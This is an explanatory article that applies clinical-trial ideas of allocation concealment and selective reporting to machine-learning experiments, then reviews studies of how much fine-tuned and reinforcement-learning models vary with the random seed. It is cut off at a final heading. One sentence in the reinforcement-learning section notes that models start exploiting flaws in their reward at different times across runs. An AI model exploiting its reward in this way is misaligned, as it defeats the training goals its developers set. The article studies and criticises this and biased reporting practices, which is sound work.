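Small blocks can reveal the next assignment even when nobody has seen the list. Suppose the antibiotic trial uses blocks of four, with two places for each drug, and the physicians learn each assignment after enrolling the patient. A physician who keeps count always knows the fourth assignment in a block, and also knows the third if the first two were the same. Averaged over the six possible orders, a third of assignments are known in advance. The physician can hold those places for mild cases when the new drug is next and for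 severe cases when the standard drug is next. If the other places go to mild and severe cases equally, two thirds of the patients on the new drug will have mild pneumonia, compared with one third on the standard drug. Recovery then takes 8 days on average with the new drug and 10 with the standard one, so the new drug appears to save two days even though it is no better and a computer drew the sequence at random.

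Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, collected anonymous accounts from more than 20 workshops for young physicians, each with 20 to 25 participants. At every workshop, more than half of those asked described at least one case in which they or a colleague had worked out a trial's treatment assignment in advance. Some had checked a list on a bulletin board before enrolling a patient. Others had held envelopes up to a light bulb, compared their weights, or opened unnumbered ones until they found the treatment they wanted. A few had taken opaque envelopes to the intense lamp in the radiology department. Even central telephone offices occasionally failed, when a physician called and obtained the next few assignments together. Many participants had worked on several trials, so we can't tell from the accounts what share of trials were subverted. The motives were often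 innocent. One physician, for example, wanted practice in a particular operation.

Systematic rules are even easier to exploit. Higgins and colleagues describe a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, in which patients admitted on odd dates received the new drugs and those admitted on even dates received conventional treatment. The trial enrolled 589 patients on odd dates and 442 on even dates, a difference much too large to be due to chance. This suggests that physicians arranged for more patients to enter on days when they would get the anticoagulant.

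### How much bias poor concealment causes

Researchers estimate the bias from poor allocation concealment by comparing trials of the same treatment that did and did not conceal allocation well. They usually work with odds ratios, which divide the odds of a bad outcome under the new treatment by the odds under the comparison treatment, so a value below 1 favours the new treatment. Dividing the odds ratio from the poorly concealed trials by the one from the well-concealed trials gives a ratio of odds ratios. If this ratio is 0.90 and the odds ratio in well-concealed trials is 0.80, the odds ratio in poorly concealed trials will typically be 0.72.

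The 10% exaggeration that RoB 2 cites comes from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016). They found a ratio of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.97), and a ratio of 0.80 for subjective outcomes alone. Schulz had earlier reported a larger exaggeration, of 30% to 40%, in an analysis of 250 trials.

A later study suggests a smaller effect. Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, analysed 2,443 trials and found a ratio of 0.92. After they adjusted for other weaknesses in the trials, the ratio moved to 0.96, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.03, which is consistent with no bias. They also found no clear difference between subjective and objective outcomes. The adjustment matters because these comparisons are observational, and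 trials with poor concealment often lack blinding too. Without adjustment, some of the apparent effect of poor concealment may come from the lack of blinding.

Results also vary by field. A 2022 review by Wang, Song and colleagues, *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, found a significant link between poor or unclear concealment and larger effects in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but in only one of six studies of continuous outcomes. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average across 46 meta-analyses (ratio 1.00, interval 0.96 to 1.04).

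Reviewers rated concealment as high risk in only 6% of the trials that Savović and colleagues studied, and as unclear in 52%. An average effect of a few percent could therefore reflect no bias in most of these trials and severe bias in a few.

### The same conditions in a training experiment

Most of the conditions that recruiters exploit are missing when a team fine-tunes copies of one checkpoint.

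| Condition | Antibiotic trial | Runs from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Units differ before treatment | Yes, for example in severity | No, all copies have the same weights |
| Somebody can see which units will do well | Partly, from symptoms and tests | No, unless they have already tried the seed |
| Units arrive singly, and somebody can delay or refuse them | Yes | No, the team makes copies on demand |
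| Somebody can foresee the next assignment | Only if concealment fails | Yes, the researcher chooses it |

The last row shows why a literal reading of RoB 2 goes wrong here. The researcher knows every assignment in advance, so a reviewer would have to answer "no" to the question about concealment, and the algorithm would propose a high risk of bias for practically every training experiment. But the knowledge is useless without the other conditions. Let *X* be a unit's prognosis, let *T* be 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the control, and let *p* be the share of units that get the new treatment. The difference in average prognosis between the arms is:

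E[*X* | *T* = 1] − E[*X* | *T* = 0] = Cov(*X*, *T*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

If *X* is the same for every unit, the covariance is zero, no matter who chose *T* or what they knew.

A seed that somebody has already tried is an exception. A researcher who knows that seed 7 did well in a pilot and then gives it to the new method is using a prognostic factor, provided that the seed's advantage carries over from the pilot.

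Experiments that start from several different checkpoints are another exception. Ten pretrained models of unequal quality differ in their likely results, and a researcher could give the better ones to the favoured method. Random allocation would prevent this. Concealment would still be easy because all ten models are available at the outset. The team can choose which models to include and then have a program assign them all at once, so there is no next assignment to anticipate.

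### Choosing seeds after seeing the results

Even if researchers cannot predict which seeds will do well, they can select the best runs after training. Suppose a new method and its baseline both average 70 points, and their scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team trains the new method with ten seeds and reports only the best run, that run will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 73.1 points. The new method would then appear to beat the baseline's average by 3.1 points. Reporting the average of the best three runs would still add 2.1 points.

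Taking the best of ten runs in both arms removes this bias only if the recipes are equally variable. If both recipes average 70 points, but the new method has a standard deviation of 4 points and the baseline has 2, their best runs will average about 76.2 and 73.1. The new method will then seem 3.1 points better only because its results vary more.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) warn about how reinforcement learning researchers choose among trained models. They say researchers most commonly chose the model with the highest mean score, but they cite Mnih and colleagues (2016) and Wu and colleagues (2017) as examples of choosing by the highest maximum. Choosing by the maximum favours erratic models over good ones. To see how erratic individual models were, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained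 model play its game 100 times. In some cases the ten models had similar distributions of scores, so a researcher who sampled only a few plays from each could have mistaken luck in play for a difference between seeds. One algorithm's scores on Q*bert fell into two clusters, and few scores were near the mean of 2,425, which lay between them.

The score of a selected run therefore contains two kinds of luck. Let *σ*ᵣ be the standard deviation of true quality between runs, *σ*ₑ the standard deviation of the error in measuring each model, and *c* the expected maximum of the chosen number of standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten. If both are normally distributed, then on average:

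apparent advantage of the best run = *c* √(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*ₑ²)

true advantage of that run = *c* *σ*ᵣ² / √(*σ*ᵣ² + *σ*ₑ²)

With both standard deviations at 2 points, the winner appears 4.4 points better than average but is really 2.2 points better. Clary and colleagues suggest scoring the selected model again on fresh games, among other corrections. This removes the luck in measurement and gives a fair estimate for that one model. The luck in training remains, so the new score still overstates what the recipe usually produces.

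Searching through more seeds makes the problem worse. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) Is All You Need*, Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images for classification. The scores did not vary much, but it was easy to find a seed that did far better or worse than average. This is expected, because the best of 10,000 normal draws is on average almost 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

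Searching for a good seed is fine if the aim is to obtain a good model, and Bethard (2022), in *We Need to Talk About Random Seeds*, counts this among the safe uses of seeds. Bethard lists two risky uses, which are fixing a single seed for replicability and comparing methods by score distributions that vary only the seed. More than half of the 85 language-processing papers that Bethard examined contained a risky use. A developer who trains ten models and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers may well have a safer product. But that model's rate of harmful answers, even when measured again, is a poor predictor of the rate for the next model trained the same way.

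### Reruns and collapsed runs

Selection can also happen one run at a time. Suppose the team takes any score below 70 for the new method as a sign that something went wrong, repeats the run with another seed and records the second score, whatever it is. It doesn't repeat any baseline runs. The team ends up repeating half of the new method's runs, which raises the method's average by 0.8 points. If the team instead repeats each low-scoring run until the score exceeds 70, the average rises by 1.6 points.

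The closest counterpart to a recruiter who turns patients away is a researcher who looks harder for bugs when a result is disappointing than when it is pleasing. This can be just as innocent, since a disappointing result is a good reason to look for bugs. But the researcher will then correct errors that lower the new method's score and miss ones that raise it.

Collapsed runs pose a harder problem, because training sometimes does fail. Suppose one run in ten collapses under either recipe and scores 20, while the rest average 70, so the average over all runs is 65. If a team drops the collapsed runs from the new method's arm, perhaps as technical failures, but keeps them in the baseline's, it will report a gain of 5 points even though the new method has no effect.

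Dropping failed runs from both arms is more even-handed but can still mislead. Suppose the new method averages 72 when it works and collapses in three runs out of ten, while the baseline is as before. Among the surviving runs, the new method leads by 2 points. Over all runs, it averages 56.4 and trails by 8.6. Both comparisons are correct, but a user who can do only one run will care more about the comparison over all runs. Excluding a run because of a power cut is harmless if the same rule applies to both arms. Running out of memory is less clearly an accident, since the recipe may have caused it.

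### Why hiding the seed does not help

Suppose an independent office drew the seeds and released each one only when its run began, as a central office does with treatment assignments in a clinical trial. Knowing a fresh seed earlier would give the team no useful information, so hiding it would make no difference. The team could still finish ten runs and report only the best one.

A researcher can try a seed, look at the score, discard the run and try another, or replay the same seed with a different recipe. A clinical trial offers no such second chance, because a physician cannot undo a patient's treatment or learn how a patient who was turned away would have fared in the trial. Concealment works by making the recruiter commit before learning the assignment, whereas the team in a training experiment has to commit before learning the outcome.

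A team can avoid selective reporting by fixing its list of seeds in advance and reporting every run. For example, it could announce that it will train both recipes with seeds 0 to 9 and then publish all twenty scores. Any reader would notice if a score were missing.

A team could still select its seeds by trying a hundred privately and then announcing the ten that did best. It could avoid this suspicion by fixing the training recipe first and then taking the seeds from a public random draw. The plan should also specify which run of each seed counts. Ordinary training software may produce a different model each time it runs the same seed, so a team could keep to its list and still choose among repeats. A simple rule is to count the first completed run and log the failed ones.

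Where training is exactly repeatable, outsiders can check a published score by repeating the run with the same seed. This can expose a false score, but it can't reveal whether researchers privately tried many seeds and reported a good one. Nobody can repeat a patient's illness, so medicine has to depend more on records made in advance, which work only if somebody compares them with the final paper. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, describes important discrepancies between registered and published outcomes, frequently in favour of statistically significant results.

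### Where RoB 2 would place these faults

RoB 2 covers all these faults in domains other than randomization. Reporting the best of ten seeds fits best under selection of the reported result. Higgins and colleagues use that domain for trialists who calculate several estimates of an effect and publish one because of its direction, size or statistical significance. One of their examples is measuring pain on several scales and reporting only the most favourable result.

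RoB 2 counts an outcome as missing only if nobody measured it. If a team scored a collapsed model and then left it out, the fault belongs under deviations from the intended treatment, which also covers inappropriate analyses, rather than under missing data. The standard remedy in trials is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every randomized participant in the assigned group regardless of what happened later. A comparable rule for training experiments would count every run the team started.

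A run that crashed before anyone could score it has a missing outcome. Missing outcomes cause bias when their absence depends on both the arm and the score the run would have had. Even a modest number can matter. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a group of 1,000 patients in which 2% of the 900 with known outcomes died. If 20% of the other 100 died, the true death rate was 3.8%, nearly double the observed 2%.

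RoB 2 does not cover outcomes that researchers measured but left out of the report entirely. If a team tests every model for harmful answers but publishes only the helpfulness scores, reviewers address the omission when they assess the whole body of evidence.

### Trials that enrol people

Concealment matters as much as ever when an experiment enrols people or their work. In a trial of AI assistance, for example, programmers might submit tasks one at a time, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Suppose the programmers know which tasks are small and take one hour, and which are large and take three, and that AI makes no difference. A programmer who can foresee the assignments might submit small tasks when AI is allowed next and large ones when it isn't. AI would then appear to cut working time by two thirds.

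The research organisation METR has run trials of this kind. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, its 2025 trial found that experienced developers working on familiar code took longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

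METR (2026) considers the follow-up an unreliable guide to the current effect. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that the trial probably underestimated the speedup.

Developers can withhold tasks in this way even when the allocation is properly concealed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* explains that developers estimated how long each task would take without AI before it was randomly assigned to a condition. A developer could keep a task out of the trial because it might go to the arm without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for one kind of task and makes no difference to another, and that all tasks take equally long without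 it. With equal numbers of each kind, AI saves 25% of the total time. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the saving among the remaining tasks is about 17%. The comparison between the arms is still fair, but it covers a different mix of tasks from the one developers normally face.

Reviewers can apply the medical tools to such trials almost unchanged. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) used RoB 2 and ROBINS-I to assess the risk of bias in studies of AI help in programming. The average gain in productivity was 0.08 standard deviations in the studies at lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those at higher risk. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.089), and the ratings combine several kinds of bias, so reviewers cannot tell how much of the difference, if any, came from poor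 concealment.

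## How much do fine-tuned models differ when only the seed changes?

Models fine-tuned with different seeds often score within about a point of each other on questions like those in their training data. On unfamiliar questions, the same models can differ by tens of points, and occasionally a run fails altogether. Between-run variance, which is how much an outcome varies among models trained with the same recipe but different seeds, therefore depends heavily on what researchers measure.

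### Early experiments with BERT

Researchers ran the largest experiments on how seeds affect fine-tuning around 2020, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Even the larger version of BERT has only 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards, so they could fine-tune it hundreds of times. Studies of newer models tend to use three to six runs.

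In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT model 2,100 times across four language tasks. Each run started from the same pretrained weights plus a new final layer of 2,048 random numbers, about 0.0006% of the model. One seed set those numbers and another set the order of the training examples. The team ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on three tasks, and of 15 seeds of each kind on the fourth.

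On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and has 2,500 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across runs. On SST, where the model classifies sentences as positive or negative and has 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. The best of the 625 RTE runs scored 77.3%, about 7 points above published results for the same model, although the team changed only the seeds.

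The starting layer and the data order contributed about equally to the variance, but fixing either one barely reduced it. If their effects added up, holding one constant would have cut the standard deviation on RTE from 6.9 to about 4.9 points, but it only fell to 6.6 or 6.7. Most of the variation therefore came from particular combinations of the two or from other sources of chance, which can't be separated with only one run per combination. Some starting layers did better than others on average, and one of them ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

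On the three smaller tasks, some runs diverged, meaning training went wrong partway through and left a model little better than one that always gives the most common answer. On two of these tasks, the scores formed two separate peaks, one for successful runs and one for diverged runs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found large differences among runs that all appeared successful. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The seed affected only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. On new MNLI questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

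McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of questions that require a model to use sentence structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. On questions like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would have scored 50%. Somebody who trained one model could have concluded that BERT cannot handle word order at all, or that it handles it moderately well.

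### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy's 100 models all started from one pretrained BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining 25 times, with new initial weights and a new order of text each time. One pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. They then fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task.

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run gave the same answer to 93.6% of ordinary MNLI questions, compared with 90.1% for two models from different pretraining runs. On the HANS questions where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3% within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on those questions varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

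Sellam and colleagues also tested systems that identify whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between each system's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and the actual share of women in that occupation. Accuracy hardly changed with the pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Because training the final system is also random, the team averaged five systems for each pretrained model. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference.

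The team then trained each model further on text with some of the pronouns swapped, which lowered the correlation by 0.16 on average (*p* = 0.001). They could show this because they compared each model with itself before and after the treatment. The treated models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a researcher who compared one treated model with an untreated model from another seed could have wrongly concluded that the treatment made the bias worse.

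### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of such results. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same low average error on new data from the same source as the training data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 has a similar defect, because both *x* = 1 and *x* = 9 satisfy it and they give different values of *x* − *y*.

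In McCoy's experiment, a rule based on matching words and a rule based on sentence structure could score almost the same on MNLI, so training for a high score did little to favour either. HANS contains the cases where the two rules give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests because they test behaviour that an ordinary test does not cover.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so training favored models that used them. If that were the only problem, repeated runs would all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues repeated training in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction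 from health records. In every field, changing arbitrary choices such as the seed produced models that had equivalent scores on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests.

### Three Greek models

Fine-tuning can be unstable even in today's language models, which are much larger than BERT and trained on far more text, as an experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos showed in August 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters and about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek. They repeated the training with three seeds, using the same configuration, and tested each model at temperature zero.

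| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

They withdrew five conclusions because this 7.7-point range was larger than any of the effects they had been interpreting. One was that carefully selected training examples were better than an arbitrary sample. In a later check, training on 15,607 selected examples scored 69.5, and training on the same number drawn at random scored 69.0. The one accuracy effect they kept, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, is based on 15 separately trained models (*p* = 0.0008).

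Most of seed 43's deficit came from logic, where it scored 35.6 and seed 42 scored 56.2. If the test's three subjects (mathematics, common sense and logic) count equally, that difference accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the two seeds. A model that gave the same answer to every logic question would score 33.3. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe one case in which changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model answered "unknown" instead, so they interpret the change as a shift in its preferred answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

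All three fine-tuned models consistently reasoned in Greek, which the original Qwen model never did in 1,000 attempts. A change this large is easy to distinguish from seed effects. However, the perfect agreement between seeds is limited evidence of stability, because a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. The length of the reasoning could have varied more, but it stayed between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers without the requested final line varied widely, from 3% to 41%.

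Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may collapse while the others cluster together. Their three scores are separated by gaps of 7.5 and 0.2 points, and three draws from a normal distribution would leave gaps that uneven only about 4% of the time, which gives the idea some support. But they noticed the pattern after seeing the scores, and one collapse in three runs is compatible with a true rate between 1% and 91%. Their estimate of the standard deviation, 4.4 points, is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Three runs of one model family are not enough to establish whether the scores scatter evenly or have two peaks, and the team treats the 7.7-point spread as an assumption when applying it to the other models in its study.

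### Other recent models

Other fine-tuning studies report much smaller spreads. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) repeated some of its experiments three times on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the training inputs were random numbers, the standard deviations on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce large spreads, but three runs are too few to rule out occasional collapse. If one run in ten collapsed, a set of three would contain no collapse 73% of the time.

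A small spread can also mean that changing the seed did not change every random part of training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Because of an oversight in the code, the seed changed the initial weights and dropout, but all three runs in each comparison saw the training data in the same order. The paper therefore presents its figures as a lower bound on the spread. Fixing the data order made little difference to the spread in Dodge's experiment, but this may not hold for other models.

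Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were almost absent with one seed and strong with another.

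Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data. The models' biases depended more on the original model than on the instruction data, and the researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The grouping by original model was statistically significant but loose, with a score of 0.10 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and training text, so the experiment shows that the choice of pretrained model matters but doesn't measure the effect of pretraining seeds.

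In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found McCoy's pattern in speech recognition. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a system that combines a speech encoder with a language model, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The word error rates of six runs differed by 0.04 percentage points on other audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. A version with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

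The seed also affected how unequally the system treated different speakers. Error rates for Black speakers, the group it served worst, spanned 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual 95% interval, which comes from one run and reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with the effect of how much the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. In a grid of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in their main measure of inequality between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. For inequality by gender and age, compression mattered far more than the seed.

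### How small differences become large ones

Summers and Dinneen (2021), who made the one-bit change to the initial weights, noted in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that the effects of chance seemed to accumulate during training. If every step enlarged a difference by 1%, a discrepancy of one part in a hundred million would reach 100% in about 1,850 steps. This may be why fixing only one of Dodge's two seeds did so little, as the remaining source of chance was enough to send training down a different path.

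Amplification matters only if training can end in different places. Simple models with a single best solution reach it on every run, so early differences fade. Neural networks have many solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Researchers picture these as valleys in a landscape where height represents error, and training as a walk downhill. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their models settled in different valleys, each as good as the others on MNLI. In support of this, Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that used sentence structure and those that matched words lay in separate valleys, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

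Collapse is a different process, because a collapsed run has not found an equally good solution. Better training settings can make it rarer. For BERT, Mosbach and colleagues recommended raising the learning rate gradually at the start and then training for longer at a lower rate.

### The argument that the variance is harmless

Models can get different test scores even when they are equally good. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that in ordinary training most of the spread in scores is noise from a finite test set. Suppose a test has 10,000 images. Every model classifies 9,000 of them correctly and has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. The models are equally good, with an average accuracy of 95%, but their scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 points. On a million images of the same kind,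 the standard deviation would be 0.016 points.

Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. After full training, the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the other runs on the second half, so almost none of their advantage carried over.

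The same data give an estimate of the real differences. Let *ε*ᵢ be the share of runs that get test example *i* wrong, and let *n* be the number of examples. If a model's mistakes on different examples are independent of one another, the variance of its test score across runs is:

(1/*n*²) Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

Any variance beyond this indicates that some models are more accurate than others on the whole distribution the test examples came from. For the fully trained classifiers, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on the whole distribution had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The table compares this with three other cases, including BERT models that Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases.

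| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, full training | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier, short training | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Smaller BERT | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Larger BERT | 2.24 | 2.08 |

These figures imply that picking the best of several runs helps much more with the larger BERT than with fully trained image classifiers. The best of ten image classifiers would on average appear 0.23 points better than its recipe's mean but really be only 0.01 points better. The best of ten runs of the larger BERT would appear 3.4 points better and really be about 3.0 points better, assuming that both kinds of variation are normally distributed. Jordan therefore considers a single run enough when true accuracy hardly varies, but accepts that repeated runs are worthwhile for the larger BERT.

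Jordan's argument also fits McCoy's ordinary test scores. On average, two of the 100 models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 MNLI questions, so one was right and the other wrong on at most 6.9%. If their mistakes were independent, the standard deviation of their scores would be at most about 0.19 points, and 100 runs would typically span up to 0.9 points. The scores spanned 1.2 points, so most of that small spread could be noise from the test set.

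### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

Test-set noise cannot explain the differences on HANS. At an average accuracy of 19%, independent mistakes could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test of about five questions, and the real test has many more. The mistakes were correlated, because a model that ignores word order will get nearly all of these questions wrong. Independent mistakes also cannot explain why one of the Greek models left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers and another in 3%, on a test of about 1,000 questions.

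To test whether the spread between seeds was noise from the test set, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accent groups. If the spread had been test-set noise, the standard deviation of this ratio across seeds should have roughly halved, from 1.27 to about 0.65. It fell only to 1.22, while the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, so the differences between the models were real. Most of the variation, however, reflected how well each model performed on Common Voice overall, not a separate tendency to treat accents unequally.

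Jordan found the same limit. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The larger figure is still small in absolute terms, far below the tens of points on HANS. Jordan says the reason for the increase is unknown. Underspecification is a plausible explanation, because training on photographs does not determine how a model should treat a sketch.

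But models that differ only in their seed can also behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. On HANS questions with passive sentences, where "the senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, all 100 of McCoy's models scored between 0% and 4%. They had all learned the same wrong rule, so repeating the training would have shown almost no variance and no sign of a problem with the MNLI test score. Seeds seem to produce large differences only on inputs for which the training data leave several answers open. This is a reason to measure between-run variance separately for each outcome, including harmful behaviour, instead of assuming it matches the variance on a standard benchmark.

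More training data can settle some of these open questions, but the amount alone does not predict the result. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training set from 460 to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed had more influence than compression on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. An earlier increase, from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, had widened the spread between seeds. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also widened it, even though the error rate on audiobooks stayed the same.

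## How much do reinforcement learning runs differ when only the seed changes?

When only the seed changes, reinforcement learning runs can differ a great deal or hardly at all. In the 2010s, simulated robots that learned from scratch sometimes reached very different scores across seeds. Recent runs that start from a capable language model usually finish within a point or two of each other on broad tests. Models with similar scores can still behave differently, though, and when a model starts to exploit a flaw in its reward varies widely between runs of the same training recipe.

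### How an early accident can grow

Because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own attempts, an early accident can affect what it learns from next. GRPO, a common method for training language models, shows how this works. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward *R*. As Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, set out, GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

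*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model solves a question 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, each earning a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. At least one attempt will succeed 34% of the time. If exactly one does, its *A* is 2.6 and the others each get −0.4, so training strongly reinforces whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, their rewards all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. One run may therefore pick up a technique on its first pass and start using it on other questions, while another run has no success to learn from until a later attempt.

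An urn of coloured balls shows how much such accidents can affect the outcome. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the first few draws hardly change the odds, and the standard deviation of the final share is only 5 points. A model whose behaviour is already well established is more like the second urn.

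In this urn, drawing a ball of either colour adds another ball of that colour. If only red draws added a ball, every urn would end up almost entirely red, and chance would affect only how long that took. By analogy, runs should diverge most in behaviours that receive equal reward. Where one behaviour clearly receives more reward, runs should differ mainly in timing.

### Ten runs of a simulated robot

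In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues used the TRPO algorithm to train HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016.

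This result is a false positive, because all ten runs came from the same recipe. With a valid test, only about one random split in 20 would be significant at the 5% level. The published figures are averages of tests along the whole learning curve, whereas a single test with five runs in each group and a *t* of 9.09 would give a *p*-value of about 0.00002. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead badly, but it doesn't show how often, because it used only one split.

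Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) report the same *t* and *p* for HalfCheetah in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, so this is apparently the same experiment and not a replication. They also split ten runs on a second robot, Hopper, and found no significant difference (*t* = 2.22, *p* = 0.18). They were interested in seeds partly because some published code included a tool for finding the best one.

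The ordinary results in Henderson's paper are better evidence of how much runs varied. On HalfCheetah, the algorithm DDPG scored an average of 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. PPO averaged 3,043, with an interval from 1,920 to 4,165. With five runs of each, a reader could not be very sure how large the gap was. But on Hopper, the interval for TRPO was narrow, from 2,854 to 3,076. The spread between runs depended on both the algorithm and the task.

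Differences between implementations could be even larger than differences between seeds. Henderson and colleagues tested three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. A researcher who used the weakest implementation as a baseline would have made almost any new method look good, no matter how many seeds they ran.

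### Twenty sets of answers from one model

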